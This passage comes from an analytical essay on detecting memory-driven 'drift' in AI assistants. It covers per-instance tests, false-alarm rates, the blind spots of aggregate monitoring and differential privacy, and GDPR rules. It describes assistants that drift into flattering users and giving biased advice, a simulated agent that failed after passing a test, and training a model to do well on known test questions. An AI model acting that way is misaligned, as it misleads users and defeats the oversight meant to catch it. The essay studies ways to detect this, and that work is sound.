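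If an assistant's true rate is 95% and its answers vary independently, its measured rate over 200 answers will typically be off by only 1 or 2 points. Random variation would therefore almost never cause a warning with a threshold of 20 points.

The number of answers needed is a bigger obstacle. Testing one subject this thoroughly for 800 million people, the number OpenAI said used ChatGPT each week in November 2025, would take 160 billion answers. Asking the 20 questions once, and continuing only if 14 or fewer answers advised caution, would reduce the total to roughly 16 billion. Daniel's assistant would fail this short test 99.8% of the time, and an unchanged one about once in 3,000 tries.

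The check also needs very little stored data. Discussing Private Safety Processing in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research argues that no system can detect behaviour over time without remembering something. A monthly drift check could need only 12 scores a year, kept on the user's phone.

### False alarms across 800 million users

Rare faults make even an accurate test produce mostly false alarms. Let $r$ be the share of instances that have drifted, $s$ the share of those that the check catches, and $f$ the share of healthy instances that it wrongly flags. The fraction of warnings that are correct is

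$$\frac{rs}{rs + (1-r)f}$$

Suppose one instance in 10,000 has drifted badly, or 80,000 among 800 million users, and the check catches 99% of them. The false-alarm rates below are also assumptions.

| False-alarm rate | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79,200 | 8 million | 1% |
| 0.1% | 79,200 | 800,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 79,200 | 80,000 | 50% |

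With a 1% false-positive rate, about 99 in 100 warnings would be false. If the check ran every month and its errors were independent, about 91 million people would get at least one false warning within a year.

Supporters can answer that the provider could run a second test whenever an instance fails the first. If two independent tests each wrongly flag 1% of healthy instances, only 0.01% would fail both. This works for random errors, but many false alarms would probably come from adaptation that the user wants. A professional investor's assistant may have good reason to leave out warnings meant for beginners, and it would fail the second test as well. To avoid these false alarms, the provider would have to write questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the user, which is harder for advice than for facts.

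The harm from false alarms also depends on what happens after a warning. If a reviewer opened the memory after every warning, a 1% false alarm rate would expose about 8 million people who had nothing wrong with their assistants. Reviewers would still read only about 100 people's notes for each real case, compared with 10,000 if they opened memories at random. But the provider could instead show the user two answers to the same question, one with memory and one without. A false alarm would then take a minute of the user's time, and nobody else would read anything.

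### What a warning gives away

A warning can reveal private information even without text attached. If a company learns that Daniel's assistant failed the questions about money, it also learns that he talks about money, because the software chose the subject from his notes. A failure on questions about delusions or suicide would reveal much more. Private Safety Processing gives OpenAI a category and a severity, which are useful for deciding how to respond but would be sensitive if they described an ordinary person's state of mind.

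Leaving the category out of the warning helps, but the provider still learns that this person's assistant is unusual. Adding noise to hide this, as differential privacy does for totals, would make the check too inaccurate to be useful. For a yes-or-no warning about one person, the usual method is to report the wrong answer some of the time. With a privacy budget of 1, the hardware would have to reverse the result in about 27% of cases, and roughly 215 million people with healthy assistants would get a warning. Even a loose budget of 5 would produce more than 5 million of these false warnings.

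It would be better to send the warning only to the user. OpenAI and Anthropic already send full alerts to the customer, which suits a bank that wants to know whether somebody has stolen an employee's password. Alerting the customer would work badly for misuse by a consumer, because the customer and the suspect would be the same person. Drift, however, often harms the user, so it makes sense to tell them, and the company needn't learn anything. Users could pass the warning on if they wanted help.

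Daniel might ignore the warning. At work, the customer is the employer, so a warning about an employee's assistant could reveal to a manager what the employee has been confiding in it.

### Checking for something else

A provider could use the same hardware to answer almost any question about a memory. Replacing "does this assistant still advise caution?" with "has this user talked to a journalist?" would require only a new question list and scoring rule. A provider might make that change under government pressure, or after an attack that made wider monitoring popular. The existing systems offer little reassurance. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, neither company had disclosed exactly what it counts as unsafe when it announced its system, and neither had published an independent audit of the design.

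A drift check could be more open than a misuse check. Attackers could use published misuse criteria to avoid detection, but most users have no reason to help their own assistant hide its drift. If the fingerprint covers the question list, a phone can withhold the memory when the list changes. This would make it much harder to change the list secretly, though a provider could still announce a broader list and require everybody to accept it.

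If the questions are public, the provider could train its model to answer those particular questions well. An outside group could instead write new questions for each round, publish only their cryptographic fingerprint beforehand, and release the text afterwards. Users would then have to trust that group, rather than the provider, until the text is released.

Each update to the model or the grader also changes the fingerprint, and somebody has to examine the new version before users can rely on it. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that sealed hardware and remote attestation can give stronger guarantees than company policy alone, but lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the remaining challenges.

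### Errors that nobody can see

An automated checker is hard to correct when nobody can see its evidence. Gogia thinks the design of Private Safety Processing is workable and that the difficulty is verifying its results. Anthropic also acknowledges that, even as automated review improves, people who review alerts add value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. Its solution for businesses is to have the customer's own staff review the alerts.

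Some errors would have a limited effect on a drift check because they affect both sides of the comparison. If a grader made random mistakes as often as the grader in Jain and colleagues' study disagreed with people, the measured fall in Daniel's score would shrink from 55 points to about 35, still well above the threshold.

Grading mistakes that depend on the memory are more dangerous. Answers with memory tend to sound warmer and mention details of the user's life. If the grader scored warmth as flattery, it would report drift in millions of assistants that hadn't drifted, and the scores alone wouldn't show why. Anyone who read a few dozen of the answers would probably notice the mistake.

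Developers can find many such problems without opening strangers' memories, by running the checker on constructed memories with known faults and on donated ones whose owners agree to let people read the answers. Users who get a warning could see the answers behind it and choose to send them in, much as OpenAI's business customers can when they appeal. The provider could also publish the checker's error rates. OpenAI's model card for its classifier of child sexual abuse images (2026) covers precision in live use and known limitations, and a drift check could have a similar document.

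Missed cases are harder to study than false alarms because they trigger no warning. In the example with a 1% false-alarm rate, the check misses 800 drifted instances among about 792 million that pass, or about one in a million. Researchers would need about 3 million volunteers with passing scores to have a 95% chance of including at least one missed case. In practice, the provider would have to use constructed memories to estimate what share of drift the check catches, even though these can miss some kinds of drift.

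## Whether aggregate figures can reveal one drifting assistant

A provider that published only totals would never have to send a warning about Daniel, but it would probably never learn that his assistant had changed. Random sampling, minimum group sizes and averaging all tend to hide a single drifting assistant, though a provider can reduce each problem by designing its monitoring differently. If the provider also uses differential privacy, it faces a mathematical limit that no analysis of the published figures can overcome.

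### Too few extra cases to notice

Each study in Anthropic's 2026 pilot with outside researchers covered about 250,000 conversations. Suppose an analyst uses a study of that size to look for a behaviour that normally appears in 0.1% of conversations. (The rate is invented, but it is close to the 0.076% that Sharma and colleagues found for severe potential to distort a user's view of reality.) The expected count is 250, but random sampling makes it vary with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{250} \approx 16$. If the analyst treats a count as unusual once it is two standard deviations too high, the behaviour must appear in about 32 extra conversations, or 1 in every 8,000, to be noticed.

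One instance can't supply that many. Sharma and colleagues assume, for illustration, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. A sample of 250,000 from one week of that traffic would include about 1 conversation in 2,800. If Daniel had ten conversations that week, the sample would have about a 0.4% chance of including any of them.

Suppose that one instance in 10,000 has drifted badly and shows the behaviour in half of its conversations. That adds only 12 or 13 cases to the expected 250, which is less than one standard deviation. A larger sample helps slowly, because the smallest detectable excess rate shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. This amount of drift would reach two standard deviations in a sample of 1.6 million conversations, slightly more than Sharma and colleagues analysed.

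Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the provider knows the normal rate exactly. If it estimates the rate from an earlier sample of the same size, both counts vary, and the excess has to be about 45 cases instead of 32 to stand out. A provider that asks 100 such questions should also expect about two of the results to look unusual by chance.

Changes in the labelling model can affect the number of flagged conversations as much as drift can. Suppose the model wrongly flags 1 harmless conversation in 2,000, and an update raises this to 1 in 1,500. Across 250,000 harmless conversations, the number flagged would rise by about 42 even though no assistant had changed.

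### Groups too small to publish

Clio, Anthropic's tool for sorting conversations into groups and describing them, discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. If the minimum is 50 conversations, a pattern in a sample of 250,000 has to appear in at least 1 conversation in 5,000 to get its own group. The 32 extra cases would be too few to form a group, even if they all had the same odd feature. With a minimum of 500, the pattern would have to appear in at least 1 conversation in 500. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums, which makes sense for privacy but will remove more rare patterns.

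Aggregate figures cannot reveal a single drifting assistant because they require a minimum number of accounts. Even if Daniel had 300 nearly identical conversations in the sample, they would all come from one account.

The software might still include his conversations in a larger group with a title like "advice on family finances". But Tamkin and colleagues warn that a broad title can hide an important subtopic, and that rare topics are especially likely to end up in badly fitting groups. They say that Clio is not useful for identifying rare patterns, such as a single example of extreme misuse, even when the consequences could be serious. It also can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

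Multiple-choice questions avoid part of this problem. The software counts the answers, so 32 extra cases raise the total even if they have too little in common to form a group. But somebody has to think of the question first. Analysts also usually want to break a total down, for example by subject, and Anthropic suppresses the overlap between two groups when it contains too few users, so the breakdown can omit the cases that the total included.

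Anthropic's safety investigations don't apply the minimums and could reveal a single instance, but they aren't aggregate monitoring, because staff can trace the results back to accounts.

### Opposite changes that cancel out

Suppose 80% of an assistant's answers about money advise caution in March, and the same share do in September. The matching figures don't prove that the assistant stayed the same, because at least four different histories would produce them.

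| What happened | Cautious answers, both months | Two September answers to one user are both cautious | One March and one September answer to one user are both cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every instance stayed at 80% | 80% | 64% | 64% |
| All began at 80%; half rose to 95% and half fell to 65% | 80% | 66% | 64% |
| Half were always at 95% and half always at 65% | 80% | 66% | 66% |
| Half fell from 95% to 65% and half rose from 65% to 95% | 80% | 66% | 62% |

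A monitor that takes one answer from each user gets 80% in all four histories, however many users it samples. Two September answers from the same user can show that instances differ, but not that any of them has changed. To tell all four histories apart, the monitor also needs to link each person's March answers to their September answers. A moderate sample is enough, since with about 1,800 users the gap between 64% and 66% would be about two standard deviations.

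Anthropic's pilot was cross-sectional, meaning it drew a new sample each time. A longitudinal study would have followed the same people. METR's part of the pilot covered periods before and after the release of a new Claude model. Comparing those periods can show a change shared by many users, but it can't show whose assistant changed.

Anthropic relies on the separate samples for privacy. In its threat model, a document listing the attacks it guards against, Anthropic argues that combining several studies is not an effective way to identify users, because each study draws its own random sample from its own period. It says it would revisit this conclusion if it ever supported longitudinal research. Linking Daniel's conversations over several months would make his drift easier to see, but would also give more information to anyone trying to identify him.

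The study of disempowerment also didn't follow the same users over time. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. They checked whether worrying conversations had become more common because people were discussing riskier subjects. Those subjects did become more common, but the rate of worrying conversations also rose within them. Signs that users were vulnerable increased too, and the researchers couldn't tell whether people had become more vulnerable, had grown more willing to say so, or were different people from those in the earlier conversations. Following the same users would at least have tested whether the change came from different people.

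Single conversations reveal some change. In most of the groups of conversations that might distort a user's view of reality, the conversations escalated as they went on, with the user building on beliefs that Claude had endorsed. Conversations in which people handed over moral judgements were more stable. But these changes occurred within one conversation, and an assistant drifts only if its memory carries them into the next.

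A longitudinal monitor also has to measure fairly often. The simulated customer-service agent that collapsed around round 60 had passed its test at round 50. If an assistant changed that suddenly between tests in March and September, the March test would show no warning sign.

### The limit set by differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's records can affect a published result, so it also limits how well that result can reveal a single drifting assistant.

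Suppose a provider publishes a report with a privacy budget of $\varepsilon$, and the guarantee covers any change to everything one user has written. Let $D$ be the data if no instance has drifted, and $D'$ the same data except that Daniel's has. Whatever rule a monitor uses, some possible reports will make it raise an alarm and the rest won't. Call the first set $A$. Ignoring the small allowance $\delta$, the guarantee gives

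$$\Pr[M(D') \in A] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D) \in A]$$

The probability on the left is the chance of detecting Daniel's drift, and the one on the right is the false-alarm rate, $\alpha$. If $k$ instances have drifted, we can get from one dataset to the other in $k$ steps, changing one user at a time. Each step multiplies the probability by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the chance of detection is at most $e^{k\varepsilon}\alpha$.

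This limit eventually exceeds 100%, at which point a second one takes over. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, give both limits for one person. For $k$ people they become

$$\text{chance of detection} \le \min\left\{ e^{k\varepsilon}\alpha,\; 1 - e^{-k\varepsilon}(1-\alpha) \right\}$$

The next table shows this calculation for a budget of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The last column is for a hypothetical report that gives the exact number of drifted instances plus the usual random noise.

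| Drifted instances | Highest possible chance of detection | Chance with a perfect count plus noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 55% | 54% |
| 5 | 99% | 83% |

An alarm that goes off falsely 1% of the time would therefore go off at most 2.7% of the time if Daniel's assistant had drifted. For five instances, the guarantee hardly limits detection, but a real monitor might still not detect them. The last column assumes a perfect count, while a count based on sampled conversations would also vary by about 16 cases, as in the earlier example.

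(Some systems, including Google's Urania, define the guarantee by adding or removing a record instead of changing one. Replacing a healthy instance with a drifted one then takes two steps, so with a budget of 1 the limit for one user is 7.4%.)

The link between differential privacy and detection is well established. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) restates the definition as constraints on false positives and false negatives. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) explains that any test of whether the data included a particular record must have either many false positives or many false negatives. These results describe what an attacker can learn, but they also apply to a well-meaning monitor that looks for Daniel's drift in the published report, because it is running the same kind of test.

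The same formula shows how loose the guarantee would have to be to detect one drifted instance. A 90% chance of detection with a 1% false-alarm rate requires a budget of at least 4.5. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, which a provider with hundreds of millions of users might want, it requires at least 9.1.

However, a large published budget can make a guarantee look weaker than it is. The US Census Bureau reported a budget of 19.61 for its 2020 redistricting data, which by itself would allow almost certain detection of one person's record. Terada and colleagues show that much of this apparent weakness comes from converting the bureau's original guarantee into a single pair of numbers. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the original guarantee is as strict as a budget of about 4.25, which limits the chance of detection to about 70%. Publishing the highest chance of detection at a stated false-alarm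 rate would therefore be more informative than publishing $\varepsilon$ alone.

### Many conversations, many reports

Urania's guarantee applies per conversation rather than per person. Changing one conversation counts as two steps under Urania's definition, so if Daniel's drift affects $n$ of his conversations, $2n$ replaces $k$ in the formula. With a budget of 1 per conversation, the highest possible chance of detection is 55% for two conversations and 99.8% for three. Razeghi notes that one person's conversations can affect both how Urania forms its groups and the counts in several of them, so the guarantee sets no fixed limit per user that holds however much they write.

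The guarantee is therefore weakest for heavy users, which makes it easier for a monitor to detect drift but also easier for an attacker to learn about the person. Razeghi's user-level method restores the limit by capping each person's influence on the totals, which removes both advantages.

Repeated reports weaken the guarantee in a similar way because their privacy budgets add up. If four monthly reports each had a budget of 1 per user, the chance of detecting one person's drift from all four together would be at most 55%.

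Continuous monitoring doesn't avoid the problem. *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy* (2025) studies software that monitors a stream of data and raises an alarm when the pattern changes. The published result is the time of the alarm, and the privacy guarantee requires that changing any one entry in the stream has little effect on that time. Such software is better suited to detecting a faulty update that affects many users from a certain date than to detecting drift in an assistant's memory of one person.

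### Drift that many instances share

These problems matter little when the same drift affects many people. If one instance in 100 had drifted in the way described earlier, the count in a sample of 250,000 would rise from 250 to about 1,500, an obvious increase. Differential privacy would hardly obscure it. With a budget of 1, the added noise would raise the standard deviation of the original count from 15.8 to 15.9. With a budget of 0.04 for this one count, the standard deviation would still be only about 39.

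OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how totals can reveal a small change. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. When a later model used such words even more, OpenAI divided the responses by the personality users had chosen. The "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. This led researchers to the cause, a training reward that favoured metaphors about such creatures.

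The goblin habit isn't drift in the sense used here, because it came from training and not from users' memories. But a provider could break down its totals in the same way by how much memory each assistant has, comparing new users with people whose assistants have a year of notes. The two groups would differ in other ways too. For a fairer test, the provider could switch memory off in a small random share of conversations and compare them with the rest. This would measure the average effect of memory without anyone reading a note.

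The goblin investigation also depended on people noticing something first. Users had complained that the model was too familiar, and a safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. An assistant that praises its user's judgement is less likely to prompt complaints.

Totals can also reveal unexpected behaviour involving memory if enough people do it. In one of the groups that Sharma and colleagues found, users treated an AI as a romantic partner and kept "memory files" to preserve its identity between sessions. That finding could give a provider reason to test how such files affect a model.

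### Computing privately, publishing a count

Differential privacy limits only what a provider publishes, so the provider's software could first run the copied-memory test on each instance and then publish only the number that failed. Opposite changes would no longer cancel out, because the software would classify each instance before adding up the results.

*Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* (2015) takes a similar approach to unusual records in general. It describes finding outliers and protecting privacy as "intrinsically conflicting tasks", because finding an outlier means pointing out a particular record, while protecting privacy means hiding whether that record is in the data. It proposes publishing statistics about outliers, such as how many there are, without identifying them.

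Suppose the software tests 100,000 instances and ten have drifted. With a privacy budget of 1, the published figure would typically be off by about one, so readers would learn roughly how common the problem is. They wouldn't learn that Daniel's assistant is one of the ten, though the software could still warn him privately.

### Weaker guarantees for unusual records

Some researchers prefer to relax differential privacy so that software can identify unusual cases. *DPOAD* (2022) argues that some relaxation is inevitable, particularly for checking whether a certain record exists. Its relaxed version applies the full guarantee to only a chosen percentage of the data.

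Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya (2019), in *How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies*, prove that anomaly detection performs badly under the strict guarantee. If adding one record changes the correct answer from "no anomaly" to "anomaly", a differentially private program must be wrong at least $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ of the time in one of the two cases. That minimum is 27% when the privacy budget $\varepsilon$ is 1 and 47.5% when it is 0.1, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

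They propose a weaker guarantee, sensitive privacy, which fully protects records that are normal or would become normal if a few other records were added or removed. Clearly abnormal records get less protection the more unusual they are. On 284,807 records from a credit-card fraud dataset, with a privacy budget of 0.1, this raised the share of true anomalies found from 52.5% to 99.7%. It worked less well on two much smaller medical datasets. It found 99.8% of the anomalies in the mammography data and 89.9% in the thyroid data, but only 20% and 31% of the records it flagged were anomalies.

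Asif and colleagues call a record anomalous if few others resemble it, so labelling one record can reveal something about the rest. This problem mostly doesn't arise with drift, because whether Daniel's assistant has drifted depends on its own memory and the developer's standard. Identifying his assistant as drifted would reveal little about other users, apart from anyone he had written about, and nearly all the loss of privacy would be his.

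*Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015), an earlier proposal, fits this situation better. It divides a population into a targeted group, such as people with an infectious disease, and a protected group of everyone else. Starting from a known case, a health agency uses contact records to decide whom to test next. The software adds noise to some of these priorities, and the agency acts only on confirmed cases, which limits what its actions can reveal about the contacts of people in the protected group. In experiments on two large social networks, the method found almost as many targets as a search without privacy protection.

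Kearns and colleagues justify the division partly by saying that few people would argue for giving terrorists the same right to privacy. That reasoning doesn't apply to Daniel, who is more like the infected patient. He has done nothing wrong, so any case for exposing him depends on the good it would do. If bad investment advice mainly harms Daniel, the provider could do most of that good by telling him alone. The argument for telling others is stronger when an assistant has become willing to help its user hurt someone.

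### Measuring how common drift is

How much these limits matter depends on how common drift is, and we can't learn that from experiments with invented users. Jain and colleagues made the right kind of comparison using real conversations, but they had only 38 participants and two weeks of data.

A provider could measure drift in individual assistants by taking a random sample of real instances and saving a copy of each one's memory state in March and again in September. Software in a sealed environment would load both copies into the same version of the model and ask questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the user. The provider would publish how many instances it tested, how many got worse by more than, say, 20 percentage points, and on which subjects, with noise added to every count.

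With a million instances and a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the test should find about 100 cases, give or take 20. Asking each instance 20 questions about one subject with each of the two memories would require 40 million answers. An unchanged assistant might fail such a short test about once in 3,000 tries, which would add roughly 330 false cases. The software would therefore have to run a longer version of the test on the few hundred instances that failed.

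A smaller study could still show that drift is rare. If 30,000 randomly chosen instances all passed a reliable test, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 instances overall had drifted on the subjects tested.

The subjects of the failures would matter as much as their total number. If most of the failing instances had become worse on the same few questions, they would probably share a fault that the provider could find and fix using totals. If the failures were scattered, with one assistant wrong about money and another about vaccines, somebody would have to look for the cause in each assistant's memory separately.

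## What data-protection law forbids, allows and requires

To explain scattered failures, a provider has to look into particular people's memories. European law mostly allows this, although Europe's general privacy rules are among the strictest. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company examine personal data for many purposes if it meets certain conditions, and a check for drift can meet most of them. The conditions are hardest to meet for notes about subjects such as health, politics and religion, and for notes that the user has deleted.

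### An employee opens Daniel's memory

Suppose Daniel lives in Dublin, and an employee of his provider opens his memory to find out whether it has changed the assistant's advice. The GDPR applies if the notes are personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. The provider holds every note under somebody's account, so all of them count, including wrong guesses by the software, such as a note that Daniel enjoys taking risks. The notes about his brother-in-law's debts are also the brother-in-law's personal data. Dash and colleagues found personal data in only 28% of ChatGPT's saved notes, but they labelled each note by its content rather than by its link to an account.

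The employee needs a purpose, because a company has to state why it collects personal data and can't later use the data for anything incompatible with that. Whether a new purpose is compatible depends on how closely it is connected with the old one, the context of collection, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for the person, and the safeguards in place. The provider saved Daniel's notes to personalize his answers, and checking whether personalization has gone wrong is closely connected with that. OpenAI lists improving model performance among the reasons its staff may read user content, so it could probably argue that it announced the purpose in advance.

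The provider also needs a legal basis. Apart from consent, the most likely one is "legitimate interests", which covers a company's own reasons for using data and has a three-part test.

1. The interest must be real and lawful. Stopping an assistant from misleading its user passes easily.
2. The use of the data must be necessary, so there must be no less intrusive method that works about as well.
3. The user's interests and rights must not outweigh the company's interest, taking into account what the user would reasonably expect.

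Opening memories at random probably fails the second part, because the copied-memory test measures drift better without anyone seeing the notes. If Daniel's assistant has already failed such a test, the provider has a stronger case for opening his memories, because the score alone doesn't show the cause. Even then, data minimisation limits the employee to what the question requires. For example, software could narrow the search first and show the employee only the two or three notes that changed the answers. Daniel could also object, and the provider would have to stop unless it had compelling reasons to continue.

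If the checks are likely to pose a high risk to users, the provider must complete an impact assessment before starting them. The regulation lists large-scale use of health data as an example of high risk. In the assessment, the provider must describe the checks, explain why they are necessary, and set out the risks and protections. If a high risk remains, the provider must consult the regulator before starting the checks.

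The GDPR's accuracy principle favours inspection, because it requires companies to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate and to correct or erase what is wrong. In Dash and colleagues' study, 9% of the notes had weak or no support in the conversation. A provider that never checks its notes against the chats could have trouble showing that it took reasonable steps. An accuracy check would still miss drift caused by true notes.

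### Notes on sensitive subjects

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, political opinions, religion, sex life and a few other subjects. A company can't use such data based on legitimate interests alone. It also needs one of a short list of exemptions, of which explicit consent is the most useful here.

A provider can't easily avoid the problem by leaving such notes out. About a third of the people in Dash and colleagues' study had health information in their notes, and the provider can't tell whose memories contain it until a person or program has read them. Article 9 also covers data that reveals sensitive facts indirectly. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice applied it to the name of a person's spouse, because the name could reveal the person's sexual orientation. A company that can't process the sensitive and ordinary data in a set separately must treat the whole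 set as sensitive. Daniel's one note about diabetes could therefore bring all 40 of his notes under the stricter rule.

His assistant already uses the diabetes note when it answers him, presumably with his explicit consent. But that consent covers only the purposes he agreed to, so the safest course would be to ask him separately whether staff may read the assistant's memory of him if a test suggests it is distorting the answers he gets.

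Consent makes the inspection lawful but leaves most instances unexamined. If one in 10,000 instances had drifted badly, a provider with 800 million users would have about 80,000 such instances. If 1% of users agreed to inspection, and their assistants were typical, the provider could study about 800 of the badly drifted instances, which is plenty for finding common causes, but not the 79,200 belonging to people who had not agreed.

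The exemptions for scientific research and substantial public interest both depend on a specific EU or national law, and a company testing its own product may not qualify. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the EU's AI Act that took effect in July 2026, broadened the rules on using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A provider might use these rules to learn whether memory makes its assistant treat people of one religion worse than others. Daniel's problem, an assistant that favors his brother-in-law's restaurant too much, would be hard to describe as bias of that kind.

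### Deleted notes and the missing baseline

The GDPR makes it hard to keep the March copy of Daniel's memory, which a tester would need to separate the effect of new notes from the effect of new weights. A company may keep personal data only as long as it needs the data, and people can demand that their data be erased in several situations, such as when they withdraw consent.

Suppose that in May Daniel deletes the note about his confidence in his own judgement. The provider would normally have to remove it from the March copy as well. The copy the tester uses in September would then no longer match the memory as it was in March, because it would lack the note that may have started the trouble.

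Keeping monthly scores instead of notes would expose much less. The scores would still be personal data while they were attached to Daniel's account, and they couldn't show whether the notes or the weights were responsible. The GDPR lets researchers refuse erasure if it would seriously impair their work, but it's uncertain whether a provider's routine checks would count as research.

The simplest lawful baseline is a copy of his data that Daniel keeps himself. The GDPR gives him a right to that copy, and Dash and colleagues' donors used the same right. The regulation makes it harder for a provider to keep old memories, but outside researchers have used this right to obtain some of their best evidence about what the memories contain.

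### The contractors who already read conversations

OpenAI contractors have been reading users' conversations, and sometimes part of their memories, for a purpose similar to checking for drift. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Internal documents showed that the contractors were training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic.

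The contractors don't see usernames, but *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they can see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. OpenAI first runs the text through a model to remove personal information. The company acknowledges on its page about the model that it can miss uncommon identifiers, and it told Cox that sensitive details can get through.

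The legal dispute is largely about whether OpenAI told users that humans may read their chats. Cox's outlet, 404 Media, asked the company where it tells them this and got no answer, but after publication OpenAI pointed to a help page. Constantin argues that the Court of Justice settled the main point in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. Under that ruling, when a company collects data that are personal for the company, it must tell people who will receive the data, even if a contractor could not work out who wrote a prompt.

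That seems right about the duty to inform, but it leaves open whether OpenAI's help page met it and whether the reading had a proper legal basis. In the United States, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action the same month. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports their claim that OpenAI misled them about privacy and let outside companies review millions of conversations without consent.

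Anthropic also uses human reviewers. It told 404 Media that they see chats only from users who have switched on the relevant setting, and only after it has removed account identifiers. A provider that wanted staff to check for drift could likewise ask users for permission first.

### Letting software do the reading

The GDPR also applies if software does the check instead of the employee, because the regulation covers automated processing as well as human reading. The provider still needs a purpose, a legal basis, and an exemption for the diabetes note.

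Sealed hardware doesn't remove these duties either. The Court of Justice has held that an organisation can be jointly responsible for processing data, even without access to it, if it helps decide why and how the data is processed. A provider that designs the test questions and ships the software would probably meet that description.

But software makes the conditions much easier to satisfy. An automated check is less intrusive, which helps with the necessity test. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, also looks more favourably on companies that anonymize data immediately and delete the originals. A test that copies Daniel's memory, produces a score and erases the copy comes close to this, although a score sent to Daniel isn't anonymous, because it is still about him. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have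 legal or similarly serious effects. Automatically closing his account might count as such a decision, but a warning on his phone wouldn't.

### When a statistic is still personal data

If a result is truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to it, and the provider can publish it or keep it indefinitely. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) set out how to judge whether a result is anonymous. The consultation on the draft closed on October 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on draft guidelines on anonymisation*.

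Under the draft, identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. Nobody has to learn their names. Data are safely anonymous if they pass three tests:

- No combination of details in the data is unique to one person.
- Nobody can link the data to other records about the same person.
- Nobody can use the data to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about one person.

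Data that fail a test may still be anonymous, but the company has to investigate further.

Totals can fail the third test. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company reports that its six engineers earn €550,000 between them, and another report puts the combined salaries of a team made up of five of them at €480,000. Anyone with both reports can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000. In another example, a manager learns that everyone on a team answered a survey and nobody gave a score above 3, so the manager knows that each of them is critical. Similarly, if a drift report showed that all nine assistants at a small employer had failed the questions about depression, the manager would learn something about each of the nine people who use them.

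The EDPB suggests testing whether a conclusion depends on Daniel's records by producing the statistics once with his data and once without. If both versions support the conclusion equally well, it comes from knowledge about people in general. Differential privacy limits the difference between two versions defined in almost exactly this way, so there is a good case that a count published with a small privacy budget is anonymous. The provider would still have to argue that the budget is small enough.

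Clio's written summaries are a harder case. Annamalai and colleagues' attack on a copy of Clio that used Claude models usually produced no diagnosis, but every diagnosis it did produce was correct. Under the draft, a technique can count as successful even if it works against only one person, as long as the attacker can be confident in the answer. The legal question would therefore be whether anybody is reasonably likely to plant the conversations the attack requires. Anthropic's random sampling makes this much less likely, and the law doesn't require the risk to be zero.

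Anthropic could not rely only on an outside researcher's written promise not to identify anyone. The EDPB doesn't treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one, though a contractual ban can support technical protections. It also warns companies not to assume that nobody would be motivated to identify people, since motives change and identification can happen by accident.

In *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells organisations to test anonymisation by imagining a "motivated intruder" who is reasonably competent, can use the internet and public records, and is willing to ask people who know the target. The intruder might be a journalist, a stalker or an estranged partner. Daniel's wife would be a good example, because she already knows about his diabetes and his brother-in-law. The privacy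 audit of Anthropic's pilot by specialists at Imperial College London was close to such a test.

A correct guess isn't enough to fail the UK test, because the intruder must have some certainty that the information is about one person and not another. But the ICO expects organisations to repeat the assessment. In its example, a public authority releases yearly statistics about a programme for three years and refuses in the fourth, because fewer people took part and more information about them had become public. A provider publishing monthly figures on drift would have to keep checking in the same way. (The ICO is reviewing this guidance because of a 2025 change in UK law.)

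Both regulators distinguish a statistic from the data behind it. Staff who can trace a Clio group back to its accounts, as Anthropic's safety investigators can, are still handling personal data. Making the statistic also counts as processing, so using software to read Daniel's chats and add one to a total requires a legal basis, and an exemption if the chats mention his health. The EDPB presumes that the existing basis and exemption carry over only when the anonymizing is part of the same activity and serves the same purposes.

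### The duty to monitor

The EU's AI Act requires some monitoring of AI systems after release, but few of its duties would require a provider to check Daniel's assistant. The most detailed ones apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. These systems must log events automatically, and their providers must collect and analyse data on their performance throughout their lifetime. Providers must generally keep the logs for at least six months, unless data-protection law provides otherwise.

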